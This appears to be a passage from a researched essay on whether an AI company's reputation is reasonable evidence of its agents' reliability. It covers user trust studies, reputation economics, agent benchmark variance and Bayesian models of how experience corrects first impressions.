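*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) isolated the effect of a company's name by putting two names on the same AI system. Half of the 403 participants, all adults in the United States, read that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and the other half read that they would talk to ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both companies were invented, and everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their opinion on either government surveillance or social media.

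Before the conversation, participants expected the model to work almost equally well under either name, but their trust in its intentions was 0.26 standard deviations lower under the Chinese name. The conversation moved them about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, with no significant difference between the names. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the name or the country afterwards, so the participants hadn't overlooked the name.

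However, the experiment tested country of origin rather than reputation. Participants had little reason to think one model was more competent, because neither company had a track record and the description called both models "state-of-the-art". Changing your mind in a debate also carries much less risk than handing over a payment card. The experiment does show that people can distrust an AI system's intentions but still expect it to work just as well and give its arguments as much weight as other people do.

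In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 116 students and staff at a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and a chatbot with the university's name and logo. Both ran on GPT-4o, although users of the university's chatbot could switch to other models. On five-point scales, people trusted the university's chatbot more (3.60 against 3.08) and said they noticed fewer made-up facts in it (3.23 against 3.85). The pattern was the same among the 68 people who had never switched models.

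The researchers also tested both chatbots, which few studies of reputation do. On 50 questions that tend to attract false answers, the university's version got 25 wrong and ChatGPT got 19 wrong. Chance could explain that gap, but the result doesn't support the belief that the university's version made fewer mistakes. On a much larger test of whether the chatbots could recognise made-up answers, the university's version scored 72% and ChatGPT 70%. Users seem to have perceived a difference in reliability where there was little or none. This is the closest thing to evidence that a name can mislead people about how well an AI system works.

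The two products differed in more than their names. ChatGPT showed a permanent warning that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot showed one only on the login page. People used ChatGPT more often and more for private purposes, so they may have asked it different questions. Among people who regularly used only one chatbot, trust in the university's version was not significantly higher than trust in ChatGPT. People who used both may have come to prefer the university's version by comparing the two.

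Another result in this survey counts against simple trust transfer. If people trust the chatbot because they trust the university, those who trust the university most should show the strongest preference for its chatbot over ChatGPT, which the university doesn't make. Each extra point of trust in the university went with 0.34 points more trust in its chatbot, but also with 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT. The difference between those figures was not significant. Most of the link may therefore come from some people being more trusting than others, and the same may be true of the 0.65 from Japan. Hannig and colleagues surveyed only 116 people, so they could have missed a modest amount of real transfer.

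### What users say about the developer

Interviews suggest that people judge some qualities of an AI system by its developer's reputation and others by their own experience. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected research centre, develops the app. Most users judged the app's ability by how often it had been right for them, but relied on the lab's reputation when judging integrity. One explained their trust in the app by saying, "I know that Cornell Ornithology Lab does excellent, excellent stuff."

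Even so, many of them checked the app's answers. They compared their photograph with its reference pictures, looked for the bird they had heard, or asked more experienced birdwatchers. Some disregarded any identification they couldn't confirm. Beginners found this harder because they didn't know enough about birds to tell whether the app was right. One assumed it must be accurate because so many people use it. Many users of AI agents also have trouble judging the results, since they don't see most of the steps. They may have to rely on the developer's reputation or the product's popularity instead of the kind of evidence experienced birdwatchers gather themselves.

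*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports a weak correlation of 0.23 between university students' ratings of ChatGPT's reputation and their trust in it. Reputation no longer predicted trust once the analysis included other factors, such as how expert and how easy to use students found ChatGPT. Students may be going by their own experience. But a good reputation may be part of why they think ChatGPT is expert, in which case the analysis hides reputation's effect, as with the manufacturer's integrity in the survey by Hurst and Sintov.

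Users in China also seem to judge an AI model's competence separately from its goodwill. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people there in early 2025 about ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The survey measured cognitive trust (confidence that the model is competent and reliable) and affective trust (emotional attachment and a sense that the model is supportive). DeepSeek scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on cognitive trust (by 0.13 standard deviations) and had a larger lead on affective trust (0.38).

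Both gaps depended on how much people trusted the government's handling of AI. Among those with low trust in it, the two models scored almost the same for cognitive trust (3.36 for DeepSeek and 3.38 for ChatGPT). Among those with high trust, DeepSeek scored 3.81 and ChatGPT 3.62. The two products differ in more than their names, and users in China often have to get around restrictions to reach ChatGPT. The survey therefore can't show how much of DeepSeek's lead comes from its origin rather than from better Chinese or easier access.

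These studies have quite different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more interesting. A company's identity seems to affect what people think of an AI system's intentions more than what they think of its competence. The German survey is the main exception, because its respondents also believed that the university's chatbot made fewer mistakes. The experiment by Kraus and colleagues doesn't show which judgement is affected more, because reputation could affect overall trust through either one.

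### Company names and AI judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the work of others, and some researchers have tested whether changing the names on that work changes the grades. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged blog posts with true, false or no labels. Claude picked its own posts as the best 60% of the time when they carried its name, but 18% when they carried Gemini's. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own even when the labels named no company. They point out that experiments with real names can't separate this self-preference from an effect of reputation. These results are not evidence about people, who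 form opinions of companies from different sources and wouldn't be judging their own work. But researchers could use the same method with people by showing them one record of an agent's work under several vendors' names.

### When a name lowers trust

An AI company's name can be a disadvantage. The university's chatbot ran on OpenAI's model, but people who used both versions trusted it more under the university's name than under OpenAI's product name. Hannig and colleagues suggest that users see a university as benevolent, with little financial motive. Privacy may have mattered even more, since the two versions differed more in privacy concerns than in trust. The university did keep chats out of model training, so users had some reason to prefer its version on privacy. A bank or hospital that puts its own name on an agent might gain trust in the same way, whichever company built the underlying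 model.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative 2023 survey of people in the United States and found that those who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, such as slowing its development. If distrust of the whole industry affects how people see individual products, vendors known mainly for AI would suffer most, while a company such as Google could still rely on the reputation of its older products. The survey didn't test this, and opinions may have changed a good deal since 2023.

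Japanese drivers trusted Brand 3 and its imagined self-driving car less than they trusted the top two brands and their cars, even though they could think of nearly as much to say about Brand 3. Almost a quarter of the words they used for it referred to recent unethical events. Cui and colleagues suspect that the scandal reduced trust, but one brand is too few to rule out other reasons.

Most of these studies compare one company name with another rather than with no name, so they can't show whether a bad name lowered trust or a good name raised it. Americans may have distrusted the intentions behind a Chinese model, or they may have placed extra trust in an American one. Likewise, Toyota's sixth place may have lowered people's trust, or its second place may have raised it. The distinction matters for agents because a bad name that keeps people from using a good agent calls for a different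 remedy from a good name that stops them checking a poor one.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. If a vendor's name raises some people's expectations and lowers other people's by as much, the average will show no effect. This could have happened in the study by Forster and colleagues. Researchers can guard against it by asking participants what they think of the company before showing them its product.

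## The case that a company's name is reasonable evidence

A traveller can't tell before a trip whether an agent will book the right room, and a vendor can describe a poor agent in the same words as a good one. People who defend relying on a company's name argue that a company with a valuable name loses more than an unknown one by selling something bad. On this view, the traveller can reasonably rely on Google's agents without admiring the company or knowing how it tests them, because Google would lose money if they kept booking the wrong night. Economists developed this argument for goods such as hamburgers and appliance motors, and its assumptions may not hold for agents.

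### What a company has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep companies honest if no court enforced their promises. In their model, buyers can check only that a product meets some minimum quality before they buy it, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A company can therefore charge the price of a good product, deliver one of minimum quality and keep the difference. It can do this only once, because buyers tell each other at no cost and stop buying from it.

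Even if every buyer hears about cheating, quality isn't guaranteed. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, a company earns no extra profit by selling honestly, so it loses nothing when customers leave. It will cheat, buyers will expect it to, and nobody will pay for quality. Good products survive only if their price includes a premium large enough to make the steady profit from honest selling worth more than the gain from cheating once.

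Suppose honest selling earns *H* in every period between purchases, cheating earns *C* once, and the interest rate per period is *r*. The honest profits are worth *H*/*r* today and the cheating profit is worth *C*/(1 + *r*), so honesty pays when

*C*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a company whose customers buy once a year gains from cheating them only if it earns more than 21 times its honest yearly profit by doing so. If customers renew every month, the monthly rate is about 0.4% and the threshold rises to about 250 times the honest monthly profit. A vendor that sells its agent by monthly subscription therefore has a strong reason to keep it working, provided that customers discover faults within the month. If customers take a year to discover the faults, the vendor can profit from them for that year.

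The price premium attracts competitors, but they can't undercut it, because buyers assume that anyone charging less is cheating. Instead, they spend the expected profit on things that would be worthless if the company lost its good name, such as a logo, advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to a hostage. An expensive advertisement is therefore some evidence of quality, whatever it shows, because the company recovers the cost only if customers come back. By this reasoning, a sports star's fee for advertising a razor is some evidence of the razor's quality, although Petty and colleagues chose sports stars as a cue with no bearing on its merits.

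A company that expects its sales to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose. So a vendor that earns little from its agent today may still have good reason to maintain its quality. But the mechanism fails if everyone knows when the company will stop selling. The company has no future sales to lose by cheating in the last period, so buyers refuse to pay for quality then. That leaves the company with no reason to maintain quality in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. A vendor that had announced that it would retire its agent would have less reason to fix the agent's faults, unless it also used the same name on products it meant to keep.

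### One name on several products

Economists call the use of one name for several products umbrella branding. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) treats the established product's reputation as a bond that the company posts for the new one. If the new product turns out to be bad, buyers may conclude that both are bad, whereas under separate names they could still believe that one of the two was good. A company that doubts its new product therefore has a reason to keep its best name off it, so buyers can take the name as a good sign.

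A company's name is reasonable evidence that its agent is reliable only if the company would lose more than it gained by putting that name on a bad one. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from an established product and could earn an extra $3 million by selling a bad agent under the same name. It would lose money overall if the agent's failures drove away more than 3% of the established business. Google has a great deal to lose in this way, but only if people who get a bad hotel booking from its agent would use its search engine less.

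Economists disagree about how often a shared name works as a signal. Wernerfelt's model assumed that launching a product under an existing name costs more than launching it under a new one. In *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (2012), he wrote that he had never liked this assumption. Sridhar Moorthy had just published an analysis that assumed the opposite. According to a summary by the marketing scholar Kevin Keller, Moorthy found that the signal works only in highly constrained situations. If a famous name is cheap to use, companies with bad products will use it too. Wernerfelt replied that the costs should include those to the old product, which is put at risk and loses some of its distinct image. He added that marketing managers he had talked to over 25 years often described their intentions in ways that only signalling seemed to explain. Their accounts are evidence of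 what managers intend, which is weaker than evidence that the products were better.

Moorthy's assumption seems to fit agents better, because a software company can add an agent to an app that people already have, under a name they already know, at almost no extra cost. Hakenes and Peitz, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, also conclude that a company may sell low-quality products under a shared name. Rasmusen (2016) extends Klein and Leffler's model to several products and finds that a reputation carries over only if the company has a monopoly on at least one of them. That would favour a company that dominates an older market over one that faces competition in all its markets.

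### Wanting a reliable agent and being able to build one

Klein and Leffler assume that every company has the same technology and chooses how good to make its product. Agents don't fit that assumption well, because a company may badly want its agent to do the same thing every time but not know how to achieve it. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which have valuable names to protect.

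Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that trust in an assistant is justified if the assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. The article is philosophical, and all six authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were writing about their own industry. They hold that such an assistant needs developers with the skill to make it capable, and with the skill, motives and commitments to make it aligned. These qualities don't guarantee a trustworthy assistant, so a user who correctly judges the developer to be skilled and well-meaning still doesn't know whether a particular assistant works.

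Users also find it hard to judge the developer, which knows far more than they do about what the assistant optimises for and which safety checks it has passed. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who trusts an assistant like a friend to book holidays, although it is designed to favour hotels and airlines that have paid for access. The assistant could book the right dates every time, and the user might never discover the bias. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside bodies such as auditors. They argue that good documentation can in some cases largely replace trust in the developer. On this view, users rely on a company's reputation in place of evidence that the company could have supplied.

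### Whether the conditions hold for agents

The threat of losing customers protects users only if users notice failures, blame the vendor for them, and can assume that the next product or version will resemble the last.

Some failures by agents are easier to notice than others. A traveller who arrives to find no room will notice, but one who paid $30 more than necessary probably won't. Users in the study by Mittal and colleagues expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to spot, which weakens this argument. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of betrayed trust. Volkswagen had one of the most valuable names in its industry, but the name gave drivers little protection for years because they couldn't measure their cars' emissions.

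Individual users also see too few results to judge an agent's reliability. If an agent gets 95% of bookings right and a traveller makes four a year, the chance of a year without mistakes is 81%. At 90% it is still 66%, so most customers of either agent would see no mistakes that year, and they could tell the two apart only by pooling their experience. This is some reason to prefer a large company. Klein and Leffler note that when news travels imperfectly, a bigger firm gains less from cheating, because a customer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from it too.

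Customers may not know which company to blame when an agent fails. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, sketch a software project in which ChatGPT does the planning, Claude the requirements, Claude Code the design, GitHub Copilot the coding, and two open-source agents the review and testing. A developer who approves the design without rereading it line by line is relying on Claude Code's work in whatever Copilot builds from it. If the finished program fails, any of several companies could be at fault. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell whose product failed, one firm's bad work hurts the whole industry, and each firm has less reason to do better. A booking agent may likewise combine one company's model, another's software and a hotel's own website. The argument still holds if customers blame the company whose name is on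 the agent, because that company then has a strong reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

Stability is the hardest condition to meet. A hamburger chain can sell much the same hamburger for decades, whereas an AI vendor may change the model behind an agent without the user noticing. A vendor may also sell several models at once that behave differently. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though larger ones tended to do better on robustness, safety and the accuracy of their stated confidence. A customer who upgrades to a vendor's best model may get an agent that succeeds more often but is harder to predict.

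### How much vendors differ

Even if a company's name gives it good incentives, the name helps predict reliability only if vendors differ. Rabanser and colleagues report that the three vendors' models "cluster similarly" on overall reliability, and they describe the small gains over 24 months as an industry-wide plateau. They did find that Claude models' stated confidence matched their results more closely than other vendors' models' did on both sets of tasks. But the most capable models from every vendor broke the fewest rules, so the choice of model within a vendor's range mattered for that part of safety.

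These are three of the best-funded AI companies, so comparing them can't show whether a famous vendor's agent is better than an unknown one's. If careless small companies sell much worse agents, a famous name could be a good reason to choose an agent over theirs, but useless for choosing between Google and OpenAI. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools and turns its output into actions.

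Changing the scaffold can matter more than changing the vendor. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models from two vendors, each with four scaffolds, on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Depending on the scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed between 8 and 11 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 between 7 and 10, and OpenAI's GPT-4o between 6 and 10. When each model had its best scaffold, GPT-4o matched Haiku and completed one task fewer than Sonnet. When the researchers repeated one of Sonnet's runs with identical settings, it completed 13 tasks instead of 11. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the vendors, but the test shows that a change of scaffold or luck can easily hide a difference between them.

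Comparing scores from different setups can also rank two models in the wrong order. For example, one vendor's model might score 90% with software adapted to it and 65% with the standard software, while a rival's scores 75% with the standard software. A buyer who sees only the 90% and the 75% would prefer the first model, although the second does better when both use the standard software.

In *DeltaScience* (2026), an evaluation on scientific problems, giving a model called HY4 a different harness raised its score by 11.0 points. Changing the model and keeping the harness made a difference of 5.1 to 6.0 points, even when the other model came from a different family. Overall, task difficulty accounted for 52.3% of the variation in scores, and the combination of model and harness accounted for 15.9%. The rest came from chance and from some combinations suiting some tasks. A user would therefore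 predict an agent's success at a particular job better from the job's difficulty than from which agent it is, let alone which company sells it.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how well rankings of agents would hold up if the evaluation were repeated under other conditions. Its coefficient runs from 0, for a ranking that is all noise, to 1, for one that would stay the same. On nine sets of tasks, rankings of complete systems (a given model with a given scaffold) scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. The lowest score came from Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites and is the closest of the nine to booking a hotel. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise that score only to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from testing with too few scaffolds.

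This result suggests that testing the actual product is useful, because a complete system's rank is stable, but that one agent is a poor guide to another that runs on the same model. However, vendors often write their own scaffolds. A company with a long record of careful software engineering might write good scaffolds for all its agents, and then its name would predict their quality even though the model's name did not. Hardy and colleagues didn't group the systems by vendor, so we can't tell from their figures whether this is true.

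None of these evaluations estimates how much of the variation in reliability is between vendors. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a design that runs every model with every harness several times, then divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, how well particular pairs work together, and chance. Researchers could adapt it to estimate the vendor's share by testing several products from each of many vendors, including obscure ones.

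### Predicting the next product from the last

An invented example shows why that share matters. Suppose vendors' average success rates have a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically lie from the overall average) of 5 percentage points. The products of any one vendor have a standard deviation of 15 points around that vendor's own average. Variances are the squares of these numbers, and they add up, so the vendor accounts for

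5² / (5² + 15²) = 25/250 = 10%

of the variance among products. The ratio has the same form as the coefficient that Hardy and colleagues used, with lasting differences on top and the total underneath.

If one of a vendor's products is 15 points better than average, the best guess is that 10% of its lead comes from the vendor and the rest from that product. The vendor's next product should then be about 1.5 points better than average. The answer changes a good deal if vendors differ more:

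| Standard deviation between vendors | Standard deviation within a vendor | Vendor's share of the variance | Expected lead of the next product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 points | 10% | 1.5 points |
| 10 points | 15 points | 31% | 4.6 points |
| 15 points | 15 points | 50% | 7.5 points |
| 25 points | 15 points | 74% | 11.0 points |

The evaluations suggest that the top row is more accurate for the leading AI companies, while a lower row might describe a market that includes careless sellers. This judgement is based on scattered comparisons, and nobody has measured these standard deviations for agents.

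Reputations usually rest on more than one product, which makes them better evidence. If three of a vendor's products are 15 points better than average, the expected lead of the next one rises from 1.5 to 3.75 points even in the top row, and with ten such products it is almost 8. Long use of a single product doesn't help in the same way. After fifteen years the traveller knows very precisely how good Google's search engine is, but that is evidence from only one product. The calculation also assumes the new product is typical of the vendor's range. An agent that spends money may have so little in common with a search engine that even 1.5 points is too high.

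When the Japanese drivers surveyed by Cui and colleagues trusted one car brand more than others, about half of that lead carried over to the brand's imagined self-driving car. If trust ratings worked like success rates, and each brand's reputation came from a single product, half would be the right amount in a market where vendors differ from each other as much as one vendor's products do. For the market in the top row, it would be five times the right amount. Reputations built on many good cars would justify carrying over more, so the drivers may have been closer to right than this comparison suggests.

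A small lead can still be worth acting on. Suppose two agents cost the same, and the traveller knows only that one vendor's previous product was 15 points better than average and the other's was exactly average. In the top row, assuming bell-shaped variation, the first vendor's agent has about a 53% chance of being the better one. With no evidence pointing the other way, that is a reason to choose it, but a poor reason to stop checking the bookings. Even for someone who knew the vendor's true average, the standard deviation around it would be 15 points, compared with just under 16 for someone who had never heard of the company.

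A company's name may be better evidence about policies that the company sets for all its products, such as whether it refunds a wrong booking, how it handles passwords, and whether hotels can pay for a better place in the results. Customers can learn some of these policies from an older product and reasonably expect them to apply to an agent. It would then be reasonable for a company's identity to affect people's opinion of an AI system's intentions more than of its competence, as it mostly did in the experiments and surveys.

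## The case that experience soon outweighs reputation

If the traveller starts with the wrong opinion of Google's agent, seeing how its bookings turn out may correct that opinion. Someone who has seen an agent book twenty hotel rooms has better evidence of its reliability than the vendor's name provides. Fuller, Serva and Benamati (2007) took this view of online shopping in *Seeing Is Believing*, calling the influence of reputation on trust and decisions transitory. If the same holds for automated products, brand's effect on initial trust in self-driving cars might last little longer than the first month of driving.

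### A first visit to a website

An older experiment on web trust only partly supports this view. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury (2004), in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, asked 343 students to imagine that their landlord wouldn't fix a broken air conditioner and that a friend had mentioned a legal advice website. Some students also read that one of the country's top 50 law firms ran the site. The researchers measured trust before the students saw the site and again after they had used it to look up their rights.

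The researchers expected the law firm's reputation to matter less after students visited the site, but its effect on their beliefs about the site's competence, honesty and goodwill hardly changed (the path coefficient was 0.13 before the visit and 0.14 after). Its effect on their willingness to rely on the site fell from 0.17 to 0.12, which wasn't a significant drop. The researchers suspected that one short visit was too little time for its effect to fade.

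When the analysis included how good students thought the site was, the effect of reputation on their beliefs fell to 0.08, while the coefficient for site quality was 0.68. Some of that fall may be misleading, because reading about the law firm may have made students like the site more. Quality here also meant how attractive and usable the site seemed. The students never found out whether the legal advice was right, so reputation was outweighed by their experience of the site's look and usability. An agent with a smooth interface could win trust the same way, before users know whether it booked the right night.

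### An agent that plays Tetris

In *Performance rather than reputation affects humans' trust towards an artificial agent* (Becker, Spannagl and colleagues, 2025), 253 people played a cooperative version of Tetris with a virtual agent. The researchers independently varied whether people read that the agent was good or bad and whether it played well or badly. According to Becker's *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, on each turn players either chose one of four pieces themselves, with no time limit, or let the agent choose. The researchers used these delegated choices to measure behavioral trust.

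Before the game, people trusted the agent more if it had a good reputation. Once they started playing, the agent's performance affected how often they delegated to it and how much they said they trusted it afterwards. Becker detected no effect of reputation during or after the game. People's stated trust also changed more when the agent's reputation and performance disagreed, as you would expect if they were learning from what they saw.

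This is the best evidence that experience outweighs reputation, because it includes what people did as well as what they said. But it concerns the agent's own reputation, not a company's. A company's reputation might fade even faster, because a company's name is less relevant than a statement about how well this agent plays. It might also fade more slowly, because people give up something they read five minutes ago more easily than an opinion they have held for fifteen years.

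Tetris also makes learning easy. Players can see at once whether a piece fits, and a bad choice has no consequences outside the game. Becker and colleagues suggest that reputation may have had little influence on behaviour because the agent was new to people and they could explore what it did. The experiment had 253 players, so it could have missed a small effect of reputation.

The effect of reputation faded over a longer period in *The Development of Overtrust*, in which people rated their trust in a robot five times on a scale from 0 to 10. The first ratings averaged 5.3 for a robot with a good reputation and 4.7 for one with a bad reputation. In the following weeks, the two groups no longer differed significantly. By the last rating, trust had fallen in both groups, but it was lower for the robot with the good reputation (2.98 against 3.87). Perhaps people who expected more were more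 disappointed. One reversal in five ratings is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that a good reputation could eventually harm a vendor whose agent doesn't live up to it.

### When the first description sticks

First impressions lasted longer when people worked with a chatbot. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six language models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. A web page described the model, giving a name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The description was true for a third of the participants, but another third saw that of a better model from the same company and the rest saw that of a worse one, so someone could use GPT-3.5 believing it was GPT-5.

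Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they were given rated it 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use, while those who expected a worse one rated it 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. The gap in ratings of the model's intelligence was larger, at 0.66 standard deviations (5.46 against 4.79 out of 7).

Everyone then did three tasks with the model: reproducing a picture, writing to an employer and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards, people who had expected too much lowered their ratings and people who had expected too little raised them. The gap narrowed, but Morabito and colleagues report that it didn't close. They don't give its final size or a significance test, so it may have been small.

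Whether the model had met a person's expectations was a good predictor of how their opinion of it changed, with coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for intelligence. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change (−0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero). People who came to feel more capable with the model also raised their ratings.

A sensible person changes their mind according to how far a result differs from what they expected, so the link with expectations isn't in itself a sign of bias. The two measures also overlap, because someone who is pleasantly surprised will say the model beat their expectations and will tend to rate it higher than before. It's more worrying that the quality of the work made no clear difference, because users who can't tell good work from bad can't learn how reliable a model is.

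That result may partly reflect poor measurement. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the average scores of human raters, who agreed with each other about as weakly. Random errors in the scores would make any real link with people's opinions look weaker. The scores still carried some information, since they were higher when people had used a better model. Participants saw no scores and had to judge for themselves whether, for example, "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" was funny.

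The description also affected how people worked, most clearly on the last task, inventing phrases. People who believed they had a better model wrote phrases about twice as similar to its wording as those who believed they had a worse one (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 means identical). If experience were erasing the description's effect on behaviour, that effect should have shrunk by then. However, inventing phrases was also the most open-ended task, and everyone did it last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the task.

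Morabito and colleagues varied which of a company's models people thought they were using, but not which company they thought had made it. Their experiment therefore shows that a claim about a product can still have an effect after an hour or so of use, but it doesn't test the effect of OpenAI's or Anthropic's reputation. It also took place in a single session, so the remaining gap could have disappeared within a week.

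### Users and non-users of the same assistant

A survey of users can show whether opinions differ after longer experience, but not whether experience changed them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 adults in the United States who used AI assistants. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with about 78% of its users. For Claude, the shares were 41% of non-users and 76% of users.

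Zou concludes that challengers such as Claude have to earn trust through use, while the reputations of the incumbents, ChatGPT and Gemini, "roughly match or exceed their users' experience". ChatGPT's figures don't fit that conclusion, because its users also trust it much more than non-users do. For Gemini, the paper gives a figure for non-users (60%) but not for users. The gap between users and non-users is larger for Claude than for ChatGPT, but almost all of that difference comes from non-users. Claude and ChatGPT are 13 points apart among non-users and only about 2 points apart among users.

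That pattern could arise because experience evens out differences in reputation, or because people tend to choose products they already trust. About 43% of those who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. Suppose using Claude never changed anyone's mind, but 58% of the people who trusted it started using it, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Then 76% of users and 41% of non-users would trust it, exactly as in the survey. People who tried Claude, disliked it and stopped using it would widen the gap further.

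Having the same person rank both products rules out differences in how trusting people are in general as an explanation. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. But some may have tried Claude because they were unhappy with ChatGPT, which could also explain the result.

Zou also treats trust mainly as confidence that a company will handle sensitive information responsibly, which experience does little to inform. Roughly 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on their conversations, and using an assistant every day doesn't reveal that. If use does raise this kind of trust, people may be concluding that a helpful product comes from a responsible company, which would be a halo effect rather than a correction of the company's reputation. Zou works for a company, Profound, so it would be useful if researchers without a commercial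 employer repeated the survey, preferably following the same people before and after they try an assistant.

### How fast an estimate should change

Experience can correct a reputation quickly in one study and slowly in another even if people learn in the same way in both. Suppose a user expects an agent to succeed 90% of the time because of its vendor's name. They hold this belief as firmly as if they had already watched the agent succeed 18 times and fail twice. Statisticians write such a belief as Beta(18, 2), a probability distribution over the possible success rates. Each success the user sees adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. The user's estimate is the first number divided by the total:

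estimate = (18 + successes seen) / (20 + tasks)

If the agent really succeeds 70% of the time, a typical user sees 14 successes in the first 20 tasks, which lowers the estimate to 32/40, or 80%. After 100 tasks with 70 successes, the estimate is 88/120, or 73%, so the company's name has little influence by then.

Users don't notice every failure, though. The table shows what happens if they take the failures they miss for successes:

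| Tasks | Notices every failure | Notices half | Notices a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| 100 | 73% | 86% | 90% |
| Long run | 70% | 85% | 90% |

A user who notices half of the agent's failures will settle on an estimated success rate of about 85%, and longer use won't change that estimate. To a user who notices a third of the failures, the agent appears to succeed 90% of the time. That matches what they expected, so they have no reason to change their mind.

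How fast the estimate falls also depends on how firmly the user held the first opinion. If the user gave the vendor's name as much weight as 200 tasks, the estimate would still be 88% after 20 tasks, even if the user noticed every failure. That is far too much weight in the invented market where one vendor's products typically lay 15 points from that vendor's average. There, an expectation of 90% deserves the weight of only about three tasks (0.9 × 0.1 / 0.15² − 1 = 3), and 20 tasks should bring the estimate down to 73%. Even the user who starts from Beta(18, 2) gives the name more weight than it deserves there.

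This helps reconcile the experiments. The Tetris players had little reason to hold on to what they had read, and they saw the result of every move. The chatbot users did only three tasks, with results that were hard to judge. If they had given the description as much weight as three tasks, and each task had provided one clear result, half the original gap should have remained after the third task. Each task involved several messages, so they had more evidence than this assumes, but a gap after three tasks doesn't prove they were learning badly.

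People may also forget. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) uses a Beta distribution to estimate a person's trust in a robot, with an ageing factor that controls how much earlier trust affects later trust. If, in the example, the user's earlier knowledge loses 5% of its weight with each new task, the estimate after 20 tasks is about 77%, compared with 80% without forgetting. After 100 tasks, the company's reputation has almost no influence. But the estimate then depends on roughly the last 20 tasks, so a run of good or bad luck can move it a lot, and it would typically be about 7 percentage points from the agent's true reliability.

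Bad experiences may count for more than good ones, according to earlier research cited in the same paper. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, a user who notices every failure and counts each one twice would settle on an estimate of 54%. A user who notices only half the failures and counts those twice would settle on 74%, because the two errors nearly cancel out. A user can therefore have a fairly accurate opinion of an agent without being good at judging its work.

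### When experience corrects a reputation

Experience should correct a company's reputation fastest for people who often give an agent the same kind of task and can see the results. A programmer who delegates ten small tasks a day and tests each one reaches 20 tasks in two days, while the traveller, who makes four bookings a year, needs five years. By then Google will probably have changed the model behind the agent several times, so the early bookings will be little guide to the current version. For people who use agents only occasionally, the company's name may always matter.

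Learning this way also exposes the user to failures, six of them in the example before the estimate has moved even halfway to the truth. That is tolerable if each failure is a clumsy sentence in a draft, but not if it is a lost year of lecture notes. Experience is also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If an agent destroys files once in every 500 tasks, a user has about an 82% chance of getting through 100 tasks without seeing it happen. The user could then know fairly accurately how often the agent succeeds and still think it is safer than it is.

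Experience corrects an undeservedly good reputation more easily than an undeservedly bad one. People who expect an agent to fail half the time may never delegate anything to it, so they never see the successes that would change their minds. Those who expect too much do use the agent, so they can discover its mistakes if they check its work carefully enough. If they check a famous company's agent less than an unknown company's, they will find fewer of its mistakes and overestimate it for longer.

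## Whether higher trust leads users to check agents less

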